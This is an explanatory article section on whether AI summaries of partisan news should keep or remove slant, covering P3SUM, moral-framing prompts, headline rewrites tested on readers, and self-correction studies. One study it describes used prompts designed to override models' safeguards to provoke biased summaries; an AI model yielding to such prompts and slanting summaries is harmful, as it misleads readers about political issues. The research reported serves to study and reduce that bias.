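Other sources may weaken the influence of a slanted summary, but they don't always eliminate it, even when they're on the same page. In the search experiment, the summary changed people's attitudes even though opposing results appeared directly below or around it.

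## Can summaries be made less slanted, and should they be?

Developers who want to correct slanted summaries first have to decide what a good summary of a partisan article looks like. One possible aim is fidelity, which means keeping the source's slant, so that a +2 article gets a +2 summary. Another is neutrality, which means removing the slant, so that every summary scores close to 0. For a neutral article, both aims call for the same summary. They conflict when the article takes a side, as in this invented column about the rent cap:

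> The senate's rent cap is theft. Politicians who have never laid a brick want to tell builders what a home is worth. Builders will leave, so tenants will face longer queues and leaking roofs. The governor must veto this bill.

| Approach | Summary |
|---|---|
| Fidelity | The rent cap is theft. It will drive builders away and hurt tenants, so the governor must veto it. |
| Neutrality | The state senate has voted to cap rent increases. Supporters say the cap would protect tenants, and critics say it would discourage building. |
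| Attribution | The columnist calls the rent cap theft, argues that it will drive builders away and hurt tenants, and urges the governor to veto it. |

The faithful summary presents the columnist's opinions as facts. The neutral one adds an argument for the cap that isn't in the column and omits the call for a veto, so a reader would not learn what the columnist wrote. No summary of this column can be both fully faithful and fully neutral, because the slant is most of the column's content.

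Attribution helps make a summary both faithful to its source and balanced. It keeps the accusation, the argument and the demand, and makes clear whose they are. But the reader still gets only one side of the debate, and "argues that" is weaker than the original wording.

Attribution also makes slant harder to measure. Because the browser audit's judge model had to ignore quoted views, it could score a column +2 and an attributed summary of it 0, even if the summary kept every claim. Some of the softening that Xia and colleagues measured may be ordinary attribution, which few editors would call a distortion.

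### Keeping the author's stance

Liu and colleagues argued for fidelity in 2023 and built P3SUM to achieve it. The system is now of historical interest. It had only 125 million parameters and was a diffusion language model, whereas the models behind today's chatbots write one token after another. P3SUM started with random noise in place of the whole summary and refined every position at once, so a classifier could check the stance of a complete draft while the model was still working on it.

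P3SUM repeated these steps 1,000 times for each summary:

1. The model reads the article and the noisy draft and predicts the finished summary, giving every possible token a score at every position.
2. A classifier estimates how likely this draft is to share the article's stance (left, centre or right).
3. The program works out which small changes to the scores would make a match more likely, and applies them.
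4. It picks high-scoring tokens, mixes in some noise (less each time) and returns to step 1.

The correction in step 3 is:

*S′* = *S* + *λ*∇*f*(*y* | *S*)

Here *S* is the set of scores, *y* is the article's stance and *f* is the classifier's estimate that the draft has that stance. The gradient ∇*f* is the change in the scores that raises the estimate fastest, and *λ* sets the size of the correction. Suppose the article is centrist and the draft contains the phrase "radical plan". If "new plan" would make the classifier more confident that the draft is centrist, the correction raises the score of "new" at the position of "radical".

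This table shows how often the summary's label matched the article's in three collections of news:

| System | Political news | CNN and *Daily Mail* | BBC |
|---|---|---|---|
| P3SUM | 54% | 55% | 55% |
| P3SUM without the stance correction | 34% | 40% | 52% |
| Best other system | 54% | 49% | 53% |

The correction clearly helped P3SUM, at least in the first two collections, but its advantage over other systems was small. Liu and colleagues report an improvement of up to 13.7% relative to the best other system's score, which is a difference of 6.7 percentage points. The same classifier both steered and graded the summaries, which should have favoured P3SUM, yet almost half of its summaries still received the wrong label.

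Liu and colleagues also tried telling other models to preserve the article's stance. They tested three large language models on three collections, and the instruction improved the match in five of the nine cases and worsened it in four. Current models follow instructions much better, so this result may no longer hold.

### Keeping words that carry a judgement

*News is More than a Collection of Facts* describes a more recent method that works with ordinary language models. The method is meant to preserve moral framing, which is language that presents an action as right or wrong. In one of the paper's examples, a 2002 news report quoted campaign groups condemning an American climate plan. A summary saying the groups "criticized" the plan would be accurate but would lose the force of the condemnation.

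The researchers used 400 articles in which people had already marked the morally loaded words. They trained a small model to find such words, then gave its list to a larger model with instructions to keep as many as possible in a 200-word summary. They compared this method with four other prompts on 60 articles that the small model had not seen in training. Crowd workers and media experts rated how well the summaries preserved the moral framing, from 1 to 5. The experts also explained their ratings, and some of their comments said that a summary had added moral framing to a neutral passage:

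| Instruction to the model | Loaded words kept | Crowd rating | Expert rating | Comments reporting added moral framing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarise the article | 5.9 | 3.15 | 2.83 | 3% |
| Preserve its moral framing | 6.5 | 3.22 | 3.46 | 14% |
| List the loaded words yourself, then keep them | 7.3 | 3.20 | 3.67 | 23% |
| Keep the words the small model found | 8.8 | 3.40 | 3.96 | 2% |
| Keep the words people had marked | 10.0 | 3.33 | 3.71 | 17% |

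Summaries written with the small model's list got the best ratings, and their advantage over those from the plain prompt was statistically significant with both groups. The difference was only a quarter of a point in the crowd's ratings. It was larger in the experts' ratings, but only eight experts took part, and they rated summaries of 24 articles, too few to rank the four special prompts reliably. In an automatic check, the extra instructions had little effect on factual accuracy, except that simply asking for moral framing lowered it slightly.

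Summaries that used the human-marked list kept the most loaded words but did not get the highest ratings. The researchers suspect that fitting in so many of these words can crowd out the article's main points.

The last column of the table matters most for amplification. When the model had to identify moral framing without help, it sometimes made neutral passages sound judgemental. If the added judgement favours a party, an instruction meant to preserve the source's slant has added slant. The study did not measure left–right slant, so it can't show how often this happened.

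### Rewriting headlines for the other side

*Can AI Debias the News?* tested whether removing slant changes how readers respond. The researchers took ten opinion headlines, with their subheadings, from the liberal outlet MSNBC, choosing those that conservatives had trusted least in a preliminary survey. They then had OpenAI's o3-mini rewrite them in two ways.

One method only replaced charged words with milder ones. The headline "Trump's new attack on the Civil Rights Act is a license to discriminate" kept its structure, but "attack" became "criticism" and "license" became "permission". The other let the model reframe the whole sentence, and the result was that Trump's action was "viewed as permitting discrimination".

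Participants read all ten headlines in a random mix of originals and rewrites. In the first experiment, 176 conservatives saw the word swaps, which had no significant effect on how biased, trustworthy or complete they found the headlines, or on their willingness to consider the writer's view. In the second, 176 conservatives and 172 liberals saw the reframed versions. Conservatives trusted these 0.37 points more than the originals on a seven-point scale, and found them less biased and slightly more complete. Liberals also trusted them more, by 0.16 points. Across both groups, willingness to consider the writer's view rose by 0.19 points.

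The researchers also asked o3-mini to predict these results by answering as each participant, given that person's age, gender, race and attitudes. The model greatly overrated most of the effects. These are the changes for conservatives:

| Rewrite | Rating | Real readers | Simulated readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word swaps | Trust (1 to 7) | +0.05 (not significant) | +0.27 |
| Word swaps | Perceived bias (0 to 6) | −0.09 (not significant) | −0.44 |
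| Reframing | Trust (1 to 7) | +0.37 | +0.54 |
| Reframing | Perceived bias (0 to 6) | −0.34 | −0.96 |

The prediction for trust in the reframed headlines was closest to the human result, and the difference could be due to chance. Five other OpenAI models also predicted that the word swaps would work. Newer models were no better, and GPT-5 made the largest overestimates on three of the four ratings of the reframed headlines. Three models predicted that liberals would dislike the reframing. A developer who relied on a model to check whether rewrites seemed fair would therefore have approved the word swaps, which real readers hardly noticed.

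The reframing also made the headlines somewhat less faithful to the originals. Other conservatives compared the two versions of each headline and judged that a factual claim had been added, removed or changed in 38% of comparisons, compared with 24% for the word swaps. The phrase "viewed as" also turns the columnist's own accusation into the opinion of unnamed people.

The reframing was also not strictly neutral, because the prompt asked for wording that "aligns with a conservative communication style". The experiment therefore shows that tailoring a headline to its audience can make it more acceptable. The researchers did not test conservative headlines on liberals, use full articles or measure changes in political opinion. They warn that the method would make a false claim easier to believe, and recommend using it only on fact-checked material.

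### Having a model correct its own summary

A developer can also have a model correct its own slanted summary after writing it. This is a form of inference-time correction, which changes how a model handles a request without retraining it. Panchagnula, Coburn and colleagues (2026) tested this approach in *Inference-Time Mitigation of Adversarial Political Bias in Large Language Models*, using five small open models and 100 transcripts of proceedings in the US Congress.

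To produce slanted summaries, the researchers used prompts with partisan wording and, in a harder test, prompts designed to override the models' safeguards. In the harder test, each model wrote a summary, reviewed it for loaded language and partisan framing, and then rewrote it using the review and the original transcript. The model needs the transcript for the rewrite because with only its slanted draft, it could delete loaded words but not restore a missing argument.

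A larger model, Qwen-3-32B, rated the summaries' neutrality from 1 (extreme bias) to 5 (no bias). These are the averages across the five models:

| Prompt | Correction | Neutrality |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | None | 4.24 |
| Partisan wording | None | 1.72 |
| Partisan wording | Model first lists the arguments on each side | 4.16 |
| Partisan wording | Model retrained to prefer neutral summaries | 3.98 |
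| Override | Self-correction | 2.47 before, 4.49 after |
| Override | Listing arguments, then self-correction | 3.47 before, 4.56 after |

The paper's abstract reports a rise from 2.14 to 4.56, but the five published baseline scores average 1.72. That baseline also comes from the prompts with partisan wording, while 4.56 comes from the override prompts. The before-and-after scores in the last two rows are a fairer comparison and still show a large improvement.

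The evidence for that improvement comes from a single judge model, without human raters, and the headline experiments show why that is risky. The corrected summaries even scored higher than those from ordinary prompts. They may really have been more neutral, or the judge may give higher scores to the cautious style that self-review produces.

The neutrality score also can't measure fidelity, because it penalises a summary for endorsing a partisan view without comparing the summary's slant with the transcript's. The researchers provoked the slant on purpose, so the large gains don't carry over to everyday summaries, which had little slant to correct.

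### Is softer news better?

Xia and colleagues give arguments for and against softening summaries. In favour, they cite research in which partisan news increased polarisation and hostility towards the other party, and negative news harmed people's well-being and drove some away from news altogether. Softer summaries might keep those people informed.

The case is stronger for removing hostility than for removing slant, because hostile posts on X affected how people felt about the other party, while the news app's slanted summaries hardly did. A summariser might therefore achieve much of the benefit by leaving out insults and keeping the argument.

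Browsers also remove some things that readers don't need. In the audit, their summaries left out the clickbait or sensationalism in 87% of the articles that used it, and were clearer than the original for 80% of the unclear articles.

Xia and colleagues point out, however, that tone and emphasis convey how important or urgent an event is. Suppose an editorial warns that a governor who ignores a court order has caused a constitutional crisis. A summary that mentions "a disagreement between the governor and the court" is calmer, but it omits that the newspaper considers this an emergency. For 78% of the most engaging articles, the summaries were also less engaging than the originals, which could put off the readers that softening is supposed to keep.

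Softening can also mislead readers about the publisher, because it removes wording that would have shown the site's partisanship. Someone who reads only mild summaries of a strongly partisan site may come to think of it as moderate and trust it more.

A summariser that aims for neutrality can still treat the parties unequally, as the browsers did when they toned down praise of Republicans more often than criticism of them. One that aims for fidelity can too, but anyone can check its summary against the article. Checking for neutrality requires agreement on where the centre is, and the parties disagree about that.

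The better aim probably depends on what the reader asked for. Someone who presses a summary button on a column presumably wants to know what the columnist thinks, which favours a faithful summary that clearly attributes the views to the columnist. Someone who asks a chatbot whether rent caps work wants to understand the issue, and one writer's slant is a poor guide to that. *News is More than a Collection of Facts* suggests showing a summary that preserves the framing next to a neutral one. Readers could then see the slant, but they would have twice as much to read.

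### What developers have published

OpenAI and Anthropic both published policies on political bias in late 2025, but neither policy covers how a model should summarise a partisan article. OpenAI wants ChatGPT to be objective by default, "with the user in control". It counts one-sided coverage as bias only if the user has not asked for one side, and it is unclear whether a request to summarise a column counts as asking for one side. OpenAI's bias test consists of questions, has no separate category for summaries and excludes answers that depend on web search.

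Anthropic wants Claude to use neutral terms rather than politically loaded ones where possible (*Measuring political bias in Claude*, 2025). A summary that followed this rule would replace some of a columnist's words. But Anthropic also wants Claude to be able to describe each side's views in terms that side would recognise and support, which favours keeping the columnist's words. A summary could partly follow both rules by using neutral wording for the model's own statements and the columnist's wording, with attribution, for the columnist's claims.

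Anthropic's even-handedness test used 1,350 pairs of requests. The tasks Anthropic lists for it include essays, stories, analysis and jokes, but not summaries, so high scores don't show that a model treats conservative and liberal articles alike when it summarizes them.

Fortune reported that Anthropic publicised its approach while the Trump administration was intensifying a campaign against what it called "woke AI". Developers may therefore face political pressure over what counts as neutral. Anthropic's standards apply to its own platforms, but businesses that build on Claude can set different ones, so a news app's summaries may not follow Anthropic's.
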